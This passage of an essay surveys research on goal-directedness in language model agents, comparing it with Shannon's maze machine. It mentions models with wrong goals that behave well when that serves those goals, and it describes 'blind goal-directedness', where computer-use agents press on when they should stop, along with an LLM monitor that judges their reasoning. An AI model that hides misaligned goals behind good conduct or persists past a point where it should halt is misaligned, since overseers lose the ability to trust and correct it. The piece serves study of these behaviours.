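*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes tests that compare an agent's actions with the best possible ones and then change its surroundings, much as Shannon moved his partitions. The tests also probe the model's internal states, because a model with the wrong goals might behave well when doing so served those goals. Shannon's machine could not deceive anyone, but looking inside it is still useful. Once it has learned the maze, it moves as if it knows where the goal is, yet none of its 50 memory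 relays records the goal's location.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a learning task that lets participants choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The finger machine also kept to the first solution that worked, but anyone can find the reason in its wiring. Newer models may behave differently.

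A model can also stick to a task when it ought to stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) calls this blind goal-directedness and tests for it in agents that operate a computer. Another language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions, with a text description of the screen at each step, and judges whether the agent showed blind intentions and, separately, whether it carried them out. The researchers chose this arrangement because it agreed best with human judges. That makes the model a good stand-in for a person reading the same record, but people can agree in seeing intentions where there are none, as 35 out of 36 did when they described the large triangle as a bully.
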